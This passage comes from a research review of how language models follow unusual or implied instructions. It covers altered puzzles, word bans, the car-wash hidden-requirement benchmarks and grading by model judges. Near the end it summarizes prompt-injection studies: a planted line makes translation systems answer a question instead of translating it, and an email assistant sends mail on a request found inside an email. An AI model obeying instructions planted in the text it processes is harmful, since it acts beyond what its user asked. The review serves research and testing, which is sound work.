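With reasoning, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models noticed the condition more often but then acted on it less often. The judge's criterion for noticing was loose, since any part of a response that resembled a step of the right solution was enough. But the drop doesn't depend on the judge, because Qwen3-32B's plain accuracy, which counts every answer, also fell from 67.7% to 37.2%. The effect varies a good deal between models. Gemini barely changed, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B had higher plain accuracy than the ordinary model the researchers paired it with (38.4% compared with 30.2%).

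Jang and colleagues then measured whether each paragraph of the reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. They called the share closer to the original the contamination ratio. Accuracy hardly changed while this ratio stayed below about 40%, but fell steeply above that. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, the ratio rose as the reasoning went on. Thinking briefly about the famous version seems to do little harm if the model returns to the problem it received.

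The researchers describe three ways models failed to apply the condition. Some considered so many interpretations that they abandoned the plain one, some treated the wording as a possible typing or translation error, and some took only part of the prompt into account. One prompt explicitly stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated this sentence as a typo and applied its usual Tower of Hanoi reasoning.

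The mathematics results deserve less trust than the puzzle results because some of the official answers are wrong, and a model that reasoned carefully would lose marks on those problems. One sample problem asks for every real number x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive integers in any order. The official answer is 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84, which is smaller.

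### When longer reasoning helps

On the puzzles, reasoning lowered the plain accuracy of a Qwen3 model from 64.5% to 38.0%. This result seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that reasoning raised the English score of Qwen3-235B, a model of the same size, from 40.3 to 54.2.

The same disagreement appears within *Inverse IFEval*. On the English Question Correction questions, Qwen3-235B scored 34.8 without reasoning and 5.9 with it. There are only 45 of these questions, but the model's Chinese score also fell, from 45.2 to 17.0, and the smaller Qwen3-30B scored lower with reasoning in both languages. Question Correction is the only question type where all four scores fell.

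Unlike the other types, Question Correction uses prompts with no instruction to do anything unusual. In one example, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they can assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response would point this out, although nobody has told the model that it may reject the question. Given a similar problem about the weight of an empty cup, with options of 25, 35, 45 and 55 grams, Claude 4 Opus correctly calculated 75 grams but chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value".

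The model discarded its own result in the cup problem and the user's condition in the rabbit puzzle. Both times, it had found something odd and got rid of it by treating the prompt as an ordinary exam question. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to do this.

Reasoning helped Qwen3-235B most when the user asked for something odd in the response itself. The gain was about 36 points for both unusual formatting and deliberately wrong answers, and 21 points for typing errors. A request for three typing errors is clearly deliberate, and a model can count the errors in a draft before it answers. But "permanently infertile" could easily be a mistake in a puzzle that normally depends on fertile rabbits. So reasoning probably helps when an unusual instruction is clearly deliberate and the model can check its response against it. It is more likely to hurt when the model can dismiss the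 instruction as a mistake. Camassa and Shiller's results fit this account, since reasoning helped their models follow a plain instruction despite many contrary examples. But this is an interpretation of separate studies, none of which varied how deliberate an instruction looked.

Reassuring Qwen3-32B that a problem contained no mistake helped only modestly, which suggests that suspicion of a mistake is not the whole problem. Jang and colleagues added statements that the problem contained no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. With three versions of the statement, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, with margins of error of about seven points either way.

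The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. OpenAI's reasoning models o3, o3-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B scored between 57 and 66 on the English Question Correction items, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. So reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model accept a flawed question. Qwen3's drop may come from its training, because a model that practises on exam questions with one right option could learn to always expect one. Neither group tested this explanation, and the two versions of Qwen3 may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

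The best length of reasoning depends on the model and the problems. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o4-mini, whose accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38.5% at the highest. The o4-mini results in the paper's main comparison are identical to those at the lowest setting, so they probably understate what the model can do.

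*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that models better at mathematical reasoning don't necessarily follow users' constraints better.

In the hospital case, the wording of the instruction may matter a lot. "Do not write an overview; list every pending action with its time" is obviously intentional, and a model can check a draft against it, so reasoning should help. "Summarize this log and leave nothing out" looks like a contradiction, because a summary always leaves something out. Long reasoning might lead a model to treat "leave nothing out" as an exaggeration by the nurse.

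### Reversed tasks without reasoning

Larger models can often follow a contrary instruction without any reasoning. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* tested five Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and reasoning switched off. The contrary instructions told them to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each instruction came in three wordings. The main measure is

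failure rate = p(correct answer under the contrary instruction | correct answer under the normal instruction)

The failure rate counts only the questions that a model can answer, so a model can't lower it by being bad at the task. The table gives the rates as percentages for four of the nine datasets.

| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of informal texts | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
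|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 95.7 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.0 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The smallest model behaved as if the contrary instruction weren't there. It gave the true sentiment of 88% of the informal texts when instructed to, and of 89% when instructed to give the opposite. The largest model nearly always complied, except in arithmetic. There it failed to follow the contrary instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model, although it solved 97% of the problems under the normal instruction. The study doesn't explain why.

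Between these extremes, the result could depend on how the instruction was worded. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. For three rates to vary that much, one must have been close to zero and another above 80%. Anyone who tested the model with only one wording could have concluded either that it follows contrary instructions or that it ignores them.

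The results for the largest model are encouraging, since much more capable models are available. But each of its responses was a letter, a word or a number. In the sentiment task, it had to reverse a single choice between "positive" and "negative". Writing a handover note requires a model to follow the unusual instruction through many sentences, which the study didn't test.

### Why naming a word can bring it about

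A hospital that wants to prevent overviews might write "Do not summarize", which names the task it forbids. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied a simpler ban of this kind in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts called for a one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana ran every prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word, and sampled 16 answers per prompt with the ban.

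Rana calls the probability of the word without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀. When P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. When P₀ was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. The fitted relationship is

log-odds of using the word = −2.95 + 2.76 × P₀

As P₀ goes from 0 to 1, the predicted rate rises from 5% to 45%. Individual prompts varied widely around this line, so pressure predicts the average rate much better than it predicts the result for any one prompt.

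Rana compared the probability of the forbidden word with and without the ban. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the word. Among the prompts with the highest pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in the successes but by only 0.19 in the failures. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, because the word can only appear in the most likely answer if its probability is still high.

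The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, so an increase makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Such increases were typical of failures with low pressure, where the model was unlikely to use the word until the ban mentioned it. In another 40% of the failures, the ban noticeably reduced the word's probability, but not enough to keep the model from using it. In the rest, the ban made little difference. Naming the word is therefore a risk, but most failures have a different cause.

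Peters and Chin-Yee suspected that their instruction to avoid inaccuracies had a similar effect. Rana's results show that mentioning a banned word can backfire in this way, though the task was much simpler and the ban usually lowered the word's probability.

### Inside the model

Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. Because the pattern is about equally common in both, it can't explain why the model fails in some cases and not others.

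Like Nadaf, Rana read off a next-token prediction after each of the model's 28 layers. Until the last six layers, the forbidden word had almost no probability, whether the model succeeded or failed. After that, in successes with high pressure, its probability rose and then fell to 0.22. In comparable failures, it kept rising to 0.86, slightly below the 0.94 it reached without the ban.

In the last layers, attention lowered the forbidden word's raw score, while the feed-forward network, the other component of each layer, raised it. For prompts with high pressure, the final layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feed-forward network therefore accounts for more of the difference between failures and successes than attention does.

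Rana also replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without the ban, one layer at a time. In the first 18 layers this had no measurable effect, because later layers could still attend to the ban in the prompt. In successes, replacing the state at the final layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average. This was inevitable because the final hidden state determines the prediction. The more informative finding is that the effect was small until the last two layers. In failures, replacing the state in the last eight layers lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had evidently made the word more likely in that group. However, Rana chose the prompts for this test to cover all levels of pressure evenly, which gave extra weight to the low-pressure failures, where a ban is most likely to backfire.

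These findings are consistent with Li, Campbell and colleagues' evidence that a task takes effect just before the answer. They also suggest that steering more attention to the ban may not be enough if the model already attends to it equally in successes and failures.

### What this suggests about "do not summarize"

It seems reasonable to infer that a ban will fail more often when the rest of the prompt makes an overview very likely, as when a nurse types "Summarize this" under a long log. An instruction that describes the wanted response, such as "List every pending action with its time", should also avoid the risk that comes with naming the unwanted one. Rana recommends such rewordings, for example replacing a ban on "Paris" with "Use only general geographic terms", but did not test them.

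Banning a whole task is very different from banning one word, though. "Do not summarize" bans a procedure, and a model could obey it while still using the word "summary". In the hospital, the nurse's own request also contains "summarize", so a ban in the system prompt would only add a second mention, which might have less effect than the first. The capital of France has no other correct one-word name, so a model that may not write "Paris" has to give a wrong or evasive answer, whereas a model that may not write an overview can write a handover, which is a normal document and a good response. For that reason alone, Rana's failure rates probably overstate how often "Do not summarize" would fail.

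A direct test would compare four system prompts, each followed by the same logs and the same request from the nurse. One would ban summaries, one would ask for the list of pending actions, one would do both, and one would do neither. If the ban alone produced more overviews than neither instruction, mentioning summaries would have encouraged them. If the prompt with both instructions did worse than the one that only asked for the list, the hospital should leave out the ban.

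### Are such instructions too artificial to matter?

Zhang and colleagues accept that hardly anyone needs a paragraph with exactly three typing errors, or wrong answers to five easy questions. They compare their questions to those in an IQ test, which can measure intelligence even though people never meet such questions in daily life. They also argue that users will always make some requests that training didn't cover, and that a model's response to strange instructions shows how well it would handle those requests.

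The comparison with IQ tests supports the benchmark only if the benchmark's scores predict something outside it. Psychologists can check IQ scores against results at school or work. Zhang and colleagues compare their rankings with those on IFEval. This shows that the two benchmarks measure different things, but not that a high-scoring model makes fewer errors in ordinary use. Some scores may also reflect a developer's choices more than a model's flexibility. GPT-OSS-120B was among the best at unusual formatting but scored only 32.6 on deliberately wrong answers in English, a result that may not bother a developer who trains models to be accurate.

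Several of the question types come up in ordinary use. People ask for prose without bullet points, change their minds halfway through a message, and want an answer based only on the document in front of them. A lawyer who asks about a contract's terms doesn't want the model to replace an unusual clause with a standard one. The altered puzzles are like everyday requests that differ from a common one in a single detail.

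The artificial tests could be harder than the hospital's case because they require a response that models have rarely practised, whereas a handover note is a familiar kind of document. They could also be easier, since most of them state the unusual requirement outright, while part of the hospital's framing only implies it. A model that ignores "do not use a list" can't be relied on to infer from a remark about the next nurse that an overview is unwelcome, and even a model that obeys the explicit instruction may miss the implied one.

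## Whether context decides the answer or only shifts it

The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash is the best-studied case of a requirement that the context only implies. A Mastodon user posted the question in February 2026, with the car wash 50 metres away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he put it to Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home.

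Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question for Opper, a company that routes requests to language models. On a single try, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk". When each model was asked ten more times, five answered correctly every time and 33 never did. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the single try, but only on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. In all ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded "walk".

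Sonar's first answer was correct, but the need to have the car there played no part in its reasoning. A correct answer therefore doesn't show how much the context affected it. The purpose of the trip might make driving somewhat more likely while the distance still makes it less likely, or it might decide the answer regardless of distance.

### Varying the distance

Context *shifts* a decision if it adds a fixed push for or against an answer. It *gates* the decision if the cue stops mattering once the context applies. With s as the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" and d as the distance, the two possibilities are

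shifting: s(d, car wash) = s(d, ordinary trip) − c, where c is a fixed amount

gating: s(d, car wash) is below zero and the same for every d

Li and colleagues tested whether context decides the answer or only shifts it, using the seven open models from their car-wash experiment and 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to walk or drive. Each score is an average over five phrasings. If the purpose of the trip decided the answer, the car-wash scores would form a flat line below zero. If it only shifted the answer, they would follow the coffee-shop curve at a lower level.

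| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift | Driving first preferred, coffee shop | Driving first preferred, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
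| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

None of the car-wash curves is flat. Their correlations with the matching coffee-shop curves range from 0.80 to 0.97, and they average 2.0 to 10.1 lower in log-odds. Even the smallest shift multiplies the odds of driving by about seven, so the models respond to the purpose of the trip. In six of the seven models, however, the shift is too small to stop them from preferring to walk when the distance is short. Qwen3-32B prefers to walk to the car wash until it is 2 kilometres away.

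GPT-OSS-120B gets the car-wash question right, but context only shifts its answer and does not decide it. The model prefers driving at every distance, and at 100 metres it got all six phrasings right. Its shift of −2.5 is much like that of GPT-OSS-20B, which got all six wrong. The larger model changes its answer because it starts with only a slight preference for walking, +0.9 at 10 metres. Its car-wash curve still follows its coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of 0.92. When the errand was a new tyre and the shop was 10 metres away, the average shift was only −0.5 and the model leaned towards walking again.

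A high correlation doesn't prove that the context shifts every score by the same amount. If the car wash halved every coffee-shop score, the correlation would still be 1. For Qwen3-4B, the gap between the two curves is 13.9 at 10 metres but averages 10.1. Halving the scores wouldn't change the distance at which a curve crosses zero, however, and every model switches to driving at a shorter distance for the car wash. The context therefore shifts the scores towards driving, and in some models it may also weaken the effect of distance. Neither effect amounts to gating, because distance still affects the scores.

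These scores also measure something narrower than the advice a model would give. Li and colleagues added the word "Final:" where the answer would begin and compared the probabilities of the two options, so the models wrote no reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B gave walking to a coffee shop the higher probability even at 100 kilometres, a choice it would be unlikely to defend in a written answer. Writing reasons can also make the answers worse. In Wunderlich's test, which required a written reason, GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" in only one of ten tries. The wording and distance also differed slightly between the two tests, so their results are only roughly comparable.

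In a separate test by Li and colleagues, changing "100m" to "100km" in the question moved the score 4 to 38 times as much as changing the errand from washing the car to buying a coffee. That ratio depends heavily on the replacement, since 100 kilometres is an extreme distance. With vaguer replacements, one model responded more to the errand than to the distance.

The same pattern appears with price. In another sweep, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price, although their scores still tended to rise and fall with those in the control. Context can shift the scores enough to keep a model right at every value tested, and then only the slope of the curve shows that the cue still has an effect.

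Li and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), whose 500 prompts cover cues such as closeness, speed and cost. The 14 models tested, which include closed ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write their answers. For 19 scenarios, HOB has strong, medium and weak versions of the same cue. Average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium and 84% with the weak, whereas gating would have made the three figures equal. For 12 of the 14 models, accuracy rose each time the cue was weakened.

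### Scoring the same scenario with and without the requirement

A model that always recommends driving would correctly answer every question about getting a car washed. HOB pairs most of its scenarios with a version that lacks the hidden requirement. In one, the user is only collecting a gift card from the car wash, so walking is fine. When a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right, 12 of the 14 models did worse on the versions without the requirement, a sign that they lean toward the cautious answer.

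To separate caution from attention to context, Li and colleagues measure how often a model gives the context-specific response in both versions. Let p_A be that rate when the requirement is present and p_R the rate when it is absent. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always drives has p_A = p_R = 1 and a selectivity of zero. A model that flips a coin also has a selectivity of zero. Perfect selectivity is 1. *Over-activation* is p_R, the rate at which a model gives the context-specific response when the context doesn't call for it. *Under-activation* is 1 − p_A, the rate at which it fails to give that response when the context does call for it.

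Balanced accuracy averages the shares of right answers in the two versions:

balanced accuracy = [p_A + (1 − p_R)] / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A benchmark that contains only traps reports p_A alone. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = [p_R − (1 − p_A)] / 2

The right-hand side is half the difference between over-activation and under-activation. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high whenever a model errs more often on the side of caution, and too low in the opposite case.

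GPT-5.4 gave the context-specific response 91.6% of the time with the requirement and 30.6% of the time without it, so its selectivity was 0.610 and its balanced accuracy was 80.5%. Its score on a test with only trap questions would have been 91.6%, or 11.1 points higher than its balanced accuracy. This gap is half the difference between its over-activation rate of 30.6% and its under-activation rate of 8.4%.

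### Results on matched pairs

HOB's pairs are poorly suited to this measure because the two versions differ in more than the requirement, including in length, by ten words on average. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, the benchmark of 100 everyday decisions in which swapping "couch" for "lamp" reverses the sensible choice. Every question offers two options, and a simple program identifies the model's choice. Trained annotators also answered the questions, and a scenario qualified only if at least four of five agreed on the better option in each version.

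Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026. The table gives the rates as percentages, with the raters for comparison.

| | Requirement present (p_A) | Requirement absent (p_R) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 |
| Human raters | 96.5 | 9.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 |
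| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 |

All ten models gave the context-specific response far more often when the scenario required it, so none was merely cautious. But they also gave it in 12% to 39% of cases where nothing required it. Every model made this error more often than it left out a required response, so ordinary accuracy overstates their performance by 4 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors when the response was required, but it ranks fourth on selectivity.

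DeepSeek V4 Pro's small lead over the raters doesn't show that it is better than people at this. The raters' answers decided which scenarios stayed in the benchmark, so their score leaves out those they disagreed on. A fair comparison would need new raters. When Wunderlich's company had 10,000 people answer the original car-wash question, 71.5% said "drive". This was only one question, and they presumably answered it less carefully than trained annotators would, but the result suggests that people in general would score lower than CORE-100's raters.

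Models mostly fail to notice a requirement in one kind of scenario, where an object has to be at the destination. Across the ten models, p_A was 73% for these scenarios and between 92% and nearly 100% for the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on them and 100% on everything else, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right. These scenarios may be harder because their prompts contain weaker cues. "Couch" suggests weight, and "flat tyre" suggests a car that can't be driven, but "get my car washed" doesn't draw attention to where the car is.

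Stating the requirement solved most of this problem. Li and colleagues added a clause that gave the missing fact, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, but didn't recommend an option. This raised p_A from 80% to 97% for Llama 4 Scout and from 87% to 98% for GPT-OSS-120B. An irrelevant clause of similar length changed the rate by at most 2.3 points, so the improvement came from the fact rather than the extra text. This is another reason for the hospital to keep its explicit rule about pending actions. The experiment doesn't show whether such clauses also reduce over-activation, because the researchers added them only to prompts where the requirement applied.

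### General prompts as a remedy

If models know the missing fact but don't use it, a general instruction to think about requirements might be enough to make them use it. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, asking them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. The table shows the change in selectivity in percentage points.

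| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.3 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.1 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −1.9 | −5.6 |

With twelve comparisons, one or two may appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, only DeepSeek R1's 4.1-point improvement remained statistically significant.

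The instruction to list conditions shows why the pairs matter. It raised DeepSeek R1's p_A by 2.6 points, which would look like a small success on a test made up only of traps. But it also raised p_R by 3.6 points, so the model had become more inclined to give the cautious answer in general and no better at telling when to give it.

An earlier version of the same paper presented this kind of prompt as a promising remedy because it improved overall scores on HOB. The share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 51% to 58%. But on prompts with a hidden requirement, that share fell from 67% to 57%. The overall gain came from prompts without a requirement, where the share rose from 28% to 58% because the model had become less cautious.

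A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. It barely changed DeepSeek R1's p_A but raised its over-activation by 31 points.

A prompt that works alone may also fail in a real application. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured reasoning prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give the correct answer, "drive", in 100 of 100 trials. With the same text inside two longer prompts like those used in a working product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The result covers only one question and one model, but the hospital's instructions would also sit inside a longer prompt, so the hospital would have to test the complete prompt.

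### Judges that know what to look for

When a second language model grades the answers, the information it is given can distort the result. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that the program had already checked for correctness. One set of grading instructions described the hidden requirement, even for the versions without it. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's grades matched the program's on only 25 of the 120 answers to versions without the requirement. With neutral instructions, they matched on all 120. For the other versions, the grades matched on every answer under both sets of instructions.

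This may explain a conflict with a companion study by three of the same researchers. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested the same four instructions on ten models, using an earlier set of scenarios and a language model as the judge. They report that every instruction made every model much more cautious, widening the gap between accuracy with and without the requirement by 28 to 65 points. On CORE-100, the first three instructions changed over-activation by between −3 and +5 points.

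The companion study also reports that this gap jumped from 9 to 66 points for DeepSeek R1 when the researchers switched on its reasoning. R1 always reasons before it answers, so an effect that large probably comes from the measurement. A judge would produce such a jump if it looked for the requirement in prompts without one and marked sensible answers as wrong, but this is a guess until somebody regrades the answers.

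The same mistake is easy to make when testing a handover assistant. A judge with a checklist of pending actions will fail a short overview even when the system prompt describes the reader as a manager who wants one.

### Evidence from other benchmarks

Tang (2026) independently found in *BrainBench* that models struggle with requirements about where an object must be. The benchmark has 100 short questions in 20 categories, and Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One category contains variations on the car-wash question, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair one's boat. Average accuracy in this category was 40%, tied for the lowest of the 20. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% overall.

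BrainBench has only five questions per category and no human baseline. The text describes ten answers per question, but the result tables contain 300 answers per model, or three per question. BrainBench also lacks paired versions, so a model could do well in this category by always taking the vehicle along. It therefore supports the finding about under-activation but can't test the one about over-activation.

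Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that include numbers inviting a calculation but are impossible to carry out as stated, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, refusing to go along with the premise 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. The researchers kept requests that had already caused a strong model to fail, so these rates don't measure how often such errors occur in everyday use. Noticing a problem often didn't change the response. GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility and then carried on with the task in 44% of its answers, and avoided the trap in 27%.

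Li and colleagues measured only models' answers, so their results can't show whether a model failed to register the requirement or registered it and didn't use it. The companion study applied a simple classifier to the last token's hidden state in two open models. The classifier predicted whether the requirement was present with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the two versions of a scenario use different words, so the classifier may have detected the wording rather than the requirement.

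Li, Krishnan and Padman then took the hidden state from a prompt that stated the requirement and copied it into a run where the prompt only implied it. This raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B but changed the log-odds by only −0.07 in GPT-OSS-20B. These measurements are more reliable than the study's prompting results because they don't involve a judge. They suggest that Qwen3-14B can use the information once it is in the right form. The researchers replaced the state at only one layer, so they don't show whether GPT-OSS-20B would respond to a change at several.

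### From distances to task words

The car-wash results apply to "summarize" only if a task word affects the model the way a short distance does. Some similarity is plausible, since both get their influence from training text and context has to outweigh it. The Bayesian account of task inference also predicts that the effects of independent clues add up in log-odds. If context only shifts the decision, an assistant could pass every test that uses a mild wording such as "Write this up" and still omit pending actions when a nurse types "Summarize".

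The car-wash question, however, differs considerably from the nurse's request for a summary. The distance to a car wash is irrelevant once the car has to be there, so a model that still gives it weight is making a mistake. The word "summarize" reflects something the person wants, so it would be wrong to ignore it altogether. A good handover note might still be brief because the nurse asked for a summary. Walking and driving are also separate choices, whereas an overview with seven of nine pending actions lies somewhere between an overview and a handover. The car-wash answer is also only one word long, while a handover note can take a page.

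Only one of Li and colleagues' sweeps varied the wording. The user needed a tyre repaired, and the description of a nearby business changed in seven steps from a small convenience store to a petrol station with a car care centre. As the description became more car-related, the scores of all six models moved towards choosing that business. But a petrol station with a car care centre may well repair tyres, so choosing it was no longer clearly wrong. The control condition also failed, because its scores never crossed from one choice to the other. Li and colleagues drew no conclusion from the sweep, so there is no direct evidence that their findings about distances also apply to wording.

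A sweep over task words could settle the matter. Researchers would write perhaps a dozen requests that differ in how strongly they suggest an overview, from "Here is today's log" through "Write this up" to "Summarize this". They would first measure the pull of each request under a neutral system prompt, as the log-odds of a response that opens as an overview rather than a list of actions. They would then repeat the measurement with the hospital's framing and fit a straight line:

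score with framing = a + b × score without framing

When a is negative, the framing shifts the decision if the slope b is close to 1 and gates it if b is close to 0. A value of b in between would mean that the framing weakens the task word's effect without cancelling it. A correlation can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a paired test with a single request, though that test could measure selectivity.

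Suppose three requests score 0.5, 2 and 4 without the framing. If the framing shifts every score down by 3, they become −2.5, −1 and +1, and the strongest request still produces an overview. The hospital would then have to strengthen its framing or keep nurses from using certain words. If the framing instead decides the answer, all three scores might end up at −2, and nurses could phrase the request however they liked.

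The tyre sweep suggests that every request has to be compatible with a handover, so "Give me one sentence" doesn't belong in the set, because it asks for something else. Nurses could check this by saying which document they would expect in reply to each request on a ward like this one. The scores without the framing also need to be averaged over many logs, because random error in them would flatten the fitted line and make a shift look more like gating.

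## Task words inside the text to be processed

The text a model is asked to process can also contain a cue that competes with the request. Suppose a nurse asks for a Spanish translation of a patient's log, and in one entry the patient's daughter asks, "Can he eat before the blood test?" The translation should include her question in Spanish, but a model might answer it.

Hwang and colleagues call this error *instructional distraction*. The user gives a single instruction, but the text to be processed looks like an instruction or a question, and the model responds to the text instead of processing it. In their example, a researcher who needs maths problems in Chinese asks a model to translate some English ones, and the model solves them. Unlike the task word in the nurse's handover request, which has too much influence, "translate" has too little here because a maths problem is itself a strong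 cue for a solution.

### Prompt injection and conflicting instructions

In *prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in a text to change what a model does with it. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, compared how systems translated short questions with and without an added line telling them to answer instead. General-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 translated 92% of the plain questions and answered 6%. With the added line, they translated 48% and answered 46%. Success rates for planted instructions are therefore a poor estimate of how often a model answers an ordinary question instead of processing it.

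The plain questions were also an easy test, since every prompt contained four sample translations. *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024), an earlier study of older models, found that even one sample translation brought the base versions of Llama 2 close to a perfect score on plain questions. The study counted a response as a translation if it ended with a question mark. By that measure, models translated 90% of Russian questions into English but only 71% of English questions into Russian. Sun and Miceli-Barone think a question distracts a model more in the language it handles best. This would fit the idea that cues gain influence through repetition in training, though these models may also have been worse at writing Russian.

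Instructional distraction also differs from a conflict between two parties' instructions, such as a hospital's and a nurse's. Someone who writes a maths textbook isn't giving the model an order, so a rule about whose instructions come first doesn't apply.

Sometimes the text contains a request meant for a human reader. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, describe an email assistant instructed to summarize the user's emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague with no malicious intent asks the recipient to confirm that the message arrived. The model, a version of Phi-3, calls the function that sends emails. A ward's log contains many similar requests, such as "Call the pharmacy at half past ten", and an assistant that could send messages might act on one.

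### DIM-Bench

Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, DIM-Bench, combines four requested tasks (rewriting, proofreading, translating and changing the style of a text) with five kinds of input. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 items, for a total of 2,000. The prompts label the two parts "Instruction:" and "Input:", so it is clear where the material begins.

GPT-4o grades each response by answering two or three yes-or-no questions, and the response passes only if every answer is the desired one. When the task is to translate a multiple-choice question into French, the response must be in French, be a multiple-choice question, and include all the options. When the text is a passage that ends in a question, the response must also consist of a passage and end with a question.

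The researchers tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed.

| Input | All models and tasks | GPT-4o, rewriting | GPT-4o, proofreading | GPT-4o, translating | GPT-4o, changing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 73.8 | 93 | 83 | 96 | 57 |
| Requests for code | 61.2 | 89 | 47 | 77 | 55 |
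| Multiple-choice reasoning questions | 49.3 | 56 | 80 | 72 | 35 |
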